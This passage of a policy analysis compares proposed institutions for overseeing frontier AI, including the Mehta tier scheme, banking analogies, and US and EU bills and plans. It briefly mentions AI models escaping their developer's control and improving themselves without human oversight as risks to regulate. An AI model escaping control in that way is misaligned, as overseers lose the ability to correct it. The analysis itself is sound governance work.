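The company has not fully disclosed which tools Model X can use, so the coordinator works with ranges for autonomy and reach and takes the top of each, 0.85 and 0.25. This raises the model's estimated ECAR from below the strictest tier's threshold of 5 × 10²⁵ to about 6.4 × 10²⁵, which places the model in that tier.

The idea is to discourage secrecy, and it is a good one. Mehta attributes Model X's place in the top tier to partial disclosure, but full disclosure of its tools alone would not move it out. With autonomy fixed at 0.70 and reach still at 0.25, ECAR would be 5.25 × 10²⁵. The company would also have to show that the model's reach was below about 0.24.

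Testing comes next:

| Tester | Hours | Independence | Access | Weighted hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| A hired outside team | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| A national AI institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

The strictest tier requires at least 1,000 weighted hours of testing, which Model X has not had. Its robustness score of 0.62 is also below the minimum of 0.75.

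A company that crosses these thresholds must restrict the model's network access and stop it from writing to the product system until an independent audit. It may not give the model more users or tools, and it must commission an independent evaluation, which also adds to the testing total. A single failed test for a dangerous ability can trigger tighter controls at once, even if the company's averages have not worsened.

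A company that trains models on the scale of Model X can offset the discount for in-house testing at little expense. Model X needs another 412 weighted hours, which its company could supply with about 1,370 more hours from its own team, or roughly nine people working for a month. Mehta wants to discount hours that repeat earlier tests, which would help, but requiring a minimum share of independent hours would be simpler and harder to get around.

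### Does this measure the system?

The example so far concerns one company, but Mehta adds several features meant to capture the sector as a whole. Companies whose failure would affect many others would face stricter requirements, as the largest banks do. Requirements would also tighten for everyone when AI progress speeds up and relax when it slows. The main signal would be how fast ECAR was rising at the leading companies, supplemented by results on dangerous abilities and standard tasks.

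This signal is flawed because autonomy and reach are measured relative to the leading model. If every company doubled its models' reach, R would not change for any of them, and the same is true of autonomy. ECAR could therefore stay flat while the whole sector became more autonomous and more widely used, which is the kind of shared build-up that macroprudential supervision is meant to catch. Mehta regards the moving standard as an advantage, but using a fixed scale alongside it would be safer.

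Adding up ECAR across companies would not reveal shared weaknesses either, because five models built on the same data have the same total as five unrelated ones. The paper relies on the coordinator to look for links such as shared training data, cloud providers, software tools and testing methods. The coordinator would raise an alarm if, for example, the same trick defeated two companies' safeguards, or several companies crossed a danger threshold in the same period.

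The coordinator would need to know how often that happens by chance. If ten companies each have a 10% chance of crossing a threshold in any quarter, independently of one another, at least two will cross it in 26% of quarters, or about once a year.

The paper contains no experiments. Mehta proposes exercises in which one team stages an incident, such as an insider stealing a company's AI agent, and another responds. Observers would time how long the responders took to assess the report and contain the problem. Such exercises could test whether the first layer works, but not whether a model with twice the ECAR is twice as dangerous, or dangerous at all. The second layer depends on ECAR and danger being related in roughly that way.

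### Where the comparison with banks breaks down

A bank's exposure is measured in euros. If it holds €10 billion of bonds and they lose a tenth of their value, it loses €1 billion. Nobody can make a similar calculation from 6.4 × 10²⁵ weighted operations. Auditors can also check a bank's accounts against those of other parties, because its loan to a company appears in that company's books as a debt. Mehta accepts that AI capability has no such accounts to audit.

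He lists other differences. No market continually reprices an AI company's safety the way investors reprice a bank's debt. AI can change within weeks, while credit booms build up over years. A central bank can lend to banks that run out of cash, but nothing comparable would help once a dangerous model had spread.

He also raises the most serious objection to his own proposal, that ratios and tiers might give false assurance by looking rigorous without the conditions that make them work in banking. He answers that the measures are a starting point to test and correct. That is a fair defence of a pilot, but it would be a weak justification for letting a company release a model because its ARS had reached 0.75.

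Even in banking, where companies may use their own models to calculate their risks, some chose assumptions that made those risks look small. The Basel rules limit this by setting a floor of 72.5% of the standard calculation. If a bank's own model gives €50 billion of risk-weighted assets and the standard method gives €100 billion, the bank has to use €72.5 billion. Mehta proposes that AI companies publish both their own ECAR and one from a standard table, so that outsiders could see the gap. But the Basel floor works because regulators have a standard method they broadly trust, and no such method exists yet for AI.

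### Crises are rare in finance too

Financial regulators' advantage over AI regulators is easy to exaggerate. Danielsson and Uthemann address a different question, whether financial authorities should use AI in their own work, but their answer depends on the data available for each kind of supervision.

Routine supervision suits AI well, they argue, because data are plentiful, the rules change slowly and a mistake usually does little harm. But a typical developed country has a systemic crisis in only one year out of 43. If the chance is the same every year, a supervisor with a 20-year career has a 62% chance of never seeing one. Crises also differ in detail, so the authorities tend to learn too late which data they needed.

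The financial system records enormous amounts of data every day, but much of it stays inside individual firms or authorities, which limits its usefulness. Past prices are also a poor guide to what happens when frightened firms react to one another, as the ten banks did. Basic gaps in the data remain. In 2016 the ESRB recommended that countries collect better data on property markets, and nine years later it was still assessing whether they had done so (ESRB, 2025).

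AI has the same problem, but worse, because general-purpose models have been in wide use for only about four years. Even if nothing in that time counts as a systemic failure, the record is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a yearly risk of up to 53%. So a regulator cannot learn the probability of an AI crisis from the record, and has to rely on tests, scenarios and judgement.

### What regulators could measure now

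Authorities can find out who depends on whom without a history of disasters to study. Before the 2008 financial crisis, it was possible to count how many banks held each bond, even though nobody knew which bonds would fail.

Financial authorities have started to look at AI, including the ESRB's scientific advisers in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2025). The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026) reports that nearly nine in ten of the euro area's most important banks use generative AI. ECB research published in November found that sharing an AI provider can expose firms to the same risks even if they use AI for different tasks, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026).

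*AI Agents in Financial Markets* (Gong, 2026) argues that the effect of AI agents on the financial system depends less on how intelligent each agent is than on how the agents are distributed and connected. Relevant factors include how varied the models are, how tightly an agent's decisions are tied to their execution, how few companies supply the infrastructure and how much supervisors can see. The framework is theoretical, and the paper's data test only how share prices react to news about AI agents, but the framework gives regulators a useful list of things to measure.

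Concentration is the easiest part of systemic risk to measure. In a hypothetical sector of 1,000 hospitals, 600 use model A, 250 use model B and 150 use model C. Two hospitals picked at random have a 44% chance of using the same model. If A and B run on one cloud service and C runs on another, the two hospitals have a 74% chance of depending on the same cloud service. A regulator who recorded only the models would think the sector was much less concentrated than it is.

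Shared faults are also measurable. Testers can give two models the same 10,000 tasks and compare

co-failure ratio = share of tasks both fail ÷ (share A fails × share B fails)

If models A and B each fail 5% of 10,000 tasks and their failures are unrelated, they should both fail about 25 of the same tasks. If they both fail 200 of the same tasks, the ratio of actual to expected shared failures is 8, and a hospital that keeps B as a backup for A is much less safe than its managers think. The tasks have to resemble real hospital work, or the ratio may reflect the test more than the models.

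To do this for a whole sector, authorities would need to know:

- which model, and which version, each important service relies on;
- which companies supply and host it;
- what the AI can do without a person's approval;
- how long the service could run without it;
- when faults occurred, and in which version.

No single company has all this information. A model's provider knows its direct customers but often not the hospitals that buy those customers' products. A hospital may not know which model is inside a product it uses. When someone downloads an open model and runs it privately, the provider may know nothing about that use. The ESRB's warning adds that even a financial firm can find it hard to establish where it uses AI.

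Finance is ahead of other sectors because EU banks already have to keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers, and authorities could ask them to add the model behind each service. Other sectors could begin with a survey. A random sample of 400 hospitals would estimate the share of hospitals using each model to within about five percentage points, with far less work than a complete register.

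These figures would show what might fail together, but not how likely a failure is. They also would not measure the harm, since losing an hour matters more in an emergency ward than in an accounts department. But a list of which hospitals use which model would be useful whether the next fault involves dates, drug doses or a security breach, so collecting it is safer than collecting data about any one danger, which may turn out to be the wrong one.

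## Institutions proposed for each task

The AI Act gives no single body the job of collecting that information across sectors. Proposals for filling gaps like this range from hiring more staff for the AI Office to requiring companies to get permission before they train a model.

*A Robust Governance for the AI Act* by Novelli, Hacker and colleagues (2024) is the academic starting point. It mapped the Act's new bodies before most of them were working. The paper found the AI Office's mission unclear and predicted that the advisory bodies would overlap. It suggested merging the Scientific Panel with the Advisory Forum and creating a hub to coordinate the many EU bodies that deal with AI. Legislators have kept the Panel and the Forum separate. But the Office now has enforcement powers and sole charge of many products, so its most important overlaps are with national authorities and the Commission's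 own platform team.

Two invented cases help compare the proposals. In the first, a provider refuses to hand over a document that the law requires. In the second, 3,000 pharmacies check prescriptions with software from dozens of suppliers, all built on one model. After an update, the model misreads one dose in 10,000. Each pharmacy handles 100 prescriptions a day, so it sees a mistake about once every 100 days and treats it as an isolated error, but together the pharmacies see about 30 a day. The pharmacies, their suppliers and the model's provider have all followed the rules.

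The pharmacy fault is probably not a systemic risk as the AI Act defines it, because weaker models misread doses too.

### A larger AI Office, or an agency outside the Commission

The simplest proposal is Pour Demain's call for at least 160 supervisory staff, which would leave the AI Office's powers unchanged. At the €350,000 per person assumed earlier, they would cost the EU budget €56 million a year. Legislators could make the companies pay instead, since the Digital Services Act already charges the largest platforms a yearly fee for their supervision. The Commission would still take the formal decisions, and the EU's courts could annul them.

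Christoph sees an advantage in central enforcement because enforcement of the EU's data protection law, which depends on 27 national authorities, some short of resources, has been slow and uneven. He also argues that platforms took the Digital Services Act more seriously once the Commission opened proceedings against a few of them. That may be true, although the weak risk assessments described earlier suggest the effect had limits.

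A larger Office would deal well with the withheld document, since the Office can already demand the document and fine the provider. More staff would help less with the pharmacies, because their complaints would go to software suppliers and national authorities. The 160 people in Brussels would not see the pattern unless somebody sent them the reports.

In June 2023, the European Parliament voted for a more independent AI Office, outside the Commission and with its own legal personality, that would mainly have coordinated national authorities. Member states and the Commission preferred to keep the Office inside the Commission, and the final law does so. The case for independence has since become stronger, because the Office now enforces the law against companies that the Commission also wants to attract, and the United States government takes the companies' side.

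An agency with full powers would face a legal obstacle because the 1958 *Meroni* judgment bars the EU's institutions from giving an outside body wide discretion over policy. The Court of Justice relaxed this rule in 2014, when it let the EU's securities regulator keep an emergency power to ban short selling, but only because the law tied that power to precise conditions. An agency could therefore fine a provider for a missing document, much as the securities regulator fines credit-rating agencies. The decision about how much risk of a cyberattack Europeans should tolerate would be harder to delegate because it involves far more discretion.

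The EU's system for medicines offers a way around the obstacle. The European Medicines Agency gives a scientific opinion, and the Commission formally decides whether to authorise the drug. An AI agency could likewise evaluate a model and publish its opinion before the Commission decided what to do. The Commission could overrule the agency, but the public would know. The medicines agency gets most of its money from fees paid by drug companies, which protects it from budget cuts but makes it depend on the industry it assesses.

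### Bodies that warn or investigate

A body that only assesses and warns would do for AI roughly what the European Systemic Risk Board does for finance. No bill proposes exactly this, but Senator Mark Warner's Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of July 2026 comes close. It would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to a frontier model at least 21 days before release. According to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*, the government could not refuse approval or order safeguards.

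The bill thus separates compulsory access from the power to give orders, both of which the AI Office holds. PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* adds that developers would have to hand over the model's weights and would face fines of at least $100,000 for each day a model stayed available without the required access. For a model that earns $10 million a day, the minimum fine would be 1% of its daily earnings.

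The bill would also set up an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board at the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The text published by Senator Warner's office (2026) defines a frontier model as one that performs well, or could be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten national security, the economy, or public health or safety. That definition might cover a model that pharmacies rely on, but an intelligence agency with three weeks and a copy of the weights is unlikely to check whether the model misreads doses.

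A warning body could find the pharmacy fault if it collected incident reports. If pharmacists reported one mistake in 20, a single European office would receive about 45 reports a month on products from several suppliers that all use the same model. If the reports were split equally among 27 national authorities, each would get only one or two a month. To link the reports, the office would still need to know which model each product used.

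An accident investigation board starts work after something has gone wrong. In a 2017 lecture, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman called for a National Algorithms Safety Board modeled on the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The NTSB can subpoena evidence about a plane crash but cannot fine an airline or ground its aircraft. It publishes the probable cause and makes recommendations, and the Transportation Department has 90 days to respond. Nobody can use the NTSB's reports as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, so witnesses have less reason to keep quiet.

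A board like the US National Transportation Safety Board could establish why an AI model misread doses, why the supplier's tests missed the error and why nobody noticed for months. It would not help if a provider withheld a document but there had been no accident. Congress funds the transport board, and regulators can reject its recommendations but cannot rewrite its findings.

The United States set up a similar body for cyberattacks, the Cyber Safety Review Board, which began work in 2022 without the power to compel evidence. In January 2025, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into telephone networks. The cyber board was much easier to close than the transport board because it rested on an executive order rather than a statute.

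### Permission before training or release

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants the government to be able to say no in advance. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes legislation based on five principles:

- developers assess the risks of their models;
- outsiders test the models and audit the companies;
- embedded evaluators, like those the AI Office is considering, work inside the companies;
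- speed limits prevent AI from improving itself without meaningful human control;
- the government can slow the most advanced development, and block training runs that look too risky.

The speed limit might be a 60-to-90-day wait before a company could use a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. Anthropic has already voluntarily begun working with embedded evaluators.

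The November essay extends a plan from June. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed that developers publish regular risk reports and engage, and presumably pay, at least one qualified independent evaluator. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), Amodei wanted compulsory testing in June for four risks: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research.

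Requiring permission before sale works well against a provider that withholds documents, because it shifts the losses from delay onto the provider. If a new model would earn €20 million a day and the provider cannot sell it until the file is complete, withholding one document for 60 days costs the provider €1.2 billion. Under the AI Act, the provider can sell the model while the file is incomplete, and any fine may come years later.

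Testing works badly for the pharmacies. Testers would need about 30,000 prescriptions to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one instance of a one-in-10,000 mistake, and they would first have to think of testing prescriptions. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*, Anthropic's draft legislation applies only when 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage are at stake, and would in effect let only the Commerce Department stop a model.

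Approval also requires a test that a model can pass or fail. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a review of OpenAI's proposed framework, found that most of the necessary measurement methods, thresholds and qualified assessors did not yet exist. OpenAI had worked out in much more detail how federal law should override state law. The review compares Anthropic's June plan to the way the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft. But aviation inspectors have decades of engineering standards to apply. An AI inspector without any would have to rely on personal judgement, and a company might prefer even a strict standard to that.

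A bill from Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner, dated 24 September 2026, would also require developers to share models with the government before release. It would establish "enforceable safety and security standards" for the most advanced AI, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue* (Grube, 2026) describes a new AI safety board under the Commerce Department. The September bill goes further than Warner's July bill because a regulator can act on a breach of an enforceable standard, not only on a refusal to give access.

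As part of a federal department, the board would presumably depend on Congress for money, and companies could challenge its decisions in court. A withheld document would be a simple case if the standards required that document. The misread doses would fall outside the board's work unless the standards covered ordinary reliability as well as dangerous abilities. The senators tried to force a vote within days, but a Republican objection blocked it (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*).

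Another bill, by senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would make developers submit advanced systems to testing by the Energy Department. Blumenthal wants the testers to look for threats to labour markets and civil liberties as well as infrastructure, according to a statement quoted in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. That scope is unusually broad for an American bill, although testing a model before release can't reveal much about how it will affect employment.

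### Licensed private verifiers

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the House of Representatives in July with the Democrat Lori Trahan. It would have private firms do most of the checking under government licence. The duties build up in three tiers, described in the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Representative Trahan's office:

| Tier | Who is in it | Added duties |
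|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, or started to | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; register; undergo a yearly audit |
| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion in three years | Retain an independent verification organisation |

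A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the verifiers. A verifier could see a company's unredacted records at any time and would continually judge whether the company had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. If the verifier concluded that a catastrophe was imminent, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce.

The Secretary could then suspend a model's development, sale or internal use. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. The company could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to the federal courts in Washington. Breaking an order would cost up to $10 million a day.

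The weakest part is the definition of "acceptable", which requires safeguards to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model brings $100 billion of benefits a year and has a 5% yearly chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected loss is $50 billion a year, so the model would be acceptable. Many people would reject that trade-off, especially if the benefits went to someone else.

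A provider that withheld a document from its verifier would risk a penalty of up to $1 million a day. A company with $200 billion in annual revenue earns that much in under three minutes, so it might well pay for a while. The verifier could still tell the government what it could not see.

The bill does not help the pharmacies. It defines a catastrophic risk as one involving at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have helped to make a weapon, committed something like a crime without meaningful oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. Thirty misread doses a day in 30 different towns meet none of these conditions, however many people they eventually harm.

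*Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes the related criticism that the government would learn a great deal but could intervene only over very large dangers. Developers must report four kinds of event, three of which, such as the theft of a model, need not have harmed anyone.

### The proposals compared

| Proposal | Main task | Who pays | Who can overrule it | Withheld document | Pharmacy fault |
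|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger AI Office | Both | EU budget | EU courts | Strong | Weak unless reports reach it |
| Independent EU agency | Both | EU budget or fees | EU courts, and the Commission if it decides | Strong if it can fine | Weak unless reports reach it |
| Body that only warns | Systemic risk | Public budget | The enforcer can ignore it | Weak without compulsory access | Good, with incident and usage data |
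| Amodei's approval plan | Systemic risk | Developers pay evaluators; public budget for officials | Probably the courts | Strong | Weak; the fault is too rare for tests |
| Schatz–Warner board | Both | Probably Congress | Courts | Strong if standards cover it | Weak unless standards cover reliability |
| FRONTIER Act verifiers | Both | Developers | Commerce Secretary, then courts | Fairly strong | None |
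| Accident board | Learning from harm | Public budget | Regulators can reject its advice | Weak unless there was an accident | Good once somebody notices |

### Should one body do both?

People who want one institution to handle both market supervision and systemic risk assessment argue mainly that it would improve access to information and speed up action. An assessor that can fine a company will get the documents it asks for, and one that can also give orders doesn't have to persuade another body that a danger is real. Testers and enforcers in the same office can also agree, before testing starts, on what evidence an order would require.

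Much of this can be done without a merger. Under Warner's July bill, the agency with compulsory access cannot order safeguards. The FRONTIER Act separates the verifier from the Secretary and sets a 72-hour deadline between them, which is shorter than the two weeks the AI Office has to consider an alert from its own Scientific Panel. Speed seems to depend more on deadlines and a duty to respond than on whether the officials belong to the same institution.

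The best argument for separation is that companies may report more candidly to a body that keeps their reports from the enforcer. Suppose a company has a near miss that nobody outside knows about. If it tells the enforcer, it faces a 30% chance of a €10 million fine, an expected cost of €3 million. If it stays silent, it faces a 10% chance of discovery and a €25 million fine, an expected cost of €2.5 million, so it stays silent. If reporting to a separate body instead cut the chance of a fine to 5%, the expected cost of reporting would fall to €0.5 million.

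For 50 years, aviation has had a reporting body that cannot punish the people who report to it. In 1976, the United States moved a confidential reporting scheme for pilots and air traffic controllers from the Federal Aviation Administration, which can punish them, to NASA. The scheme now receives more than 100,000 reports a year. Pilots have a personal reason to use it, because a report can spare them a penalty for an unintentional mistake. AI companies also worry about lawsuits and share prices, so they might be less forthcoming even with a body that could not fine them.

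An office that both supervises the market and assesses systemic risk can also encourage companies to report incidents. If the fine for concealment rose to €40 million, a company that stayed silent would face an expected fine of €4 million, so it would report. The Commission could also promise leniency, as it does in competition cases, where the first cartel member to confess can avoid a fine. Higher fines and leniency both work better when concealment is likely to be discovered, which is doubtful for incidents inside a company's own network.

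A separate assessor may also pay more attention to harm that builds up slowly. An enforcer has deadlines to meet and court cases against named companies, and these usually take priority over problems such as doctors gradually losing skills or local news declining. Hacker and colleagues cite critics who object that the AI Act defines and manages systemic risk at the level of the model, although much of the harm appears in products and their use. They also cite a fear of "risk theatre", in which companies and officials make a show of managing risk without reducing it. An assessor with no cases to win would be freer to study society, but it could become irrelevant because nobody would have to read its reports.

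Market supervision and systemic risk assessment therefore need different arrangements for different kinds of information. An enforcer should be able to compel documents that the law requires, whichever body assesses the risks. Companies and their staff are more likely to disclose near misses and early signs of trouble if they can report them confidentially to a body other than the enforcer. Confidentiality should cover the report itself but not the underlying facts, so that a company could not put its server records off limits by mentioning them in a report.

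### Capture, politics, paperwork and money

Critics of Amodei's plan suspect that Anthropic wants to write its own rules. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure can cause a race to the bottom but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the November version of the plan was received coolly outside the company. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture".

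Amodei replies that a leading company can pull its competitors towards better practices, because good employees and customers choose the more responsible firm. It would be better for someone other than the company to set the standard. A letter to the Senate from a coalition of civil society groups, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), asks the government to set binding standards with compulsory, independent audits. If the law does this, it matters much less which company first suggested the standards.

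The FRONTIER Act would require a verifier only for companies that have spent $10 billion in three years, so the objection that such rules would shut out small rivals is weak here. The bill's problem is that those companies choose and pay the firm that judges them. Supporters quoted by Capitol Releases expect a competitive market of verifiers accountable for "real-world outcomes", but competition could just as easily reward the most lenient verifier. Annual reports on verifiers' independence by Congress's audit office would help Congress notice the problem but would not remove its cause.

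There is good evidence for a stronger remedy. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran a two-year experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the usual system, in which factories chose and paid their auditors, auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when they were above it. In the experimental group, auditors were assigned at random, received a fixed fee from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. They reported more truthfully, and the factories polluted less. AI models are harder to measure than smokestack emissions, but the method is not specific to smokestacks, and Congress could require the same arrangement for AI verifiers.

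Political pressure affects every public body on the list. The Commission could withhold an order to avoid a trade dispute, and a Commerce Secretary could suspend the models of a company that had annoyed the president. The FRONTIER Act addresses the second danger by requiring written findings, expiry dates and court review, all of which were missing when the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June. Federal officials could restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophe only under the Act, but an administration could still cite another reason, such as export control.

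Formal independence protects an institution only partly, because whoever controls its budget and appointments keeps some influence. Long fixed terms, multi-year funding and a duty to publish would make interference harder, or at least more visible.

Companies complain most about paperwork. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes an industry objection to the "aggressive auditing regime" and data-sharing in the draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act. Hacker and colleagues report similar worries in Europe, where overlapping laws could require several conflicting assessments of the same risk. Two oversight bodies would add to the paperwork if each designed its own forms.

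A shared file in which each body could see the parts it was entitled to would solve most of the problem. The FRONTIER Act goes further by barring states from imposing new duties on frontier developers in the areas it covers, which would affect the laws in California and New York. In its letter, the coalition opposes accepting such a ban in exchange for a federal standard, because a weak federal standard could replace stronger state ones. Congress could keep the shared file without the ban by letting states add requirements only where the file lacked information they needed.

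Large providers could afford to fund a larger AI Office. If ten of them split the €56 million equally, each would pay €5.6 million, which is less than 0.003% of turnover for a company with €200 billion in annual revenue. A start-up could not afford an equal share, so a fee would have to rise with revenue.

Recruiting qualified staff would be harder than securing funding. Independent evaluators are already scarce, and an enforcer, a separate assessor and several licensed verifiers would all be trying to hire them. One team of testers shared by these bodies would make better use of them than several small teams. An assessor that only issued warnings could then manage with a modest staff of its own, mostly statisticians, economists and people who know how hospitals or pharmacies work, who are much easier to recruit than evaluators.
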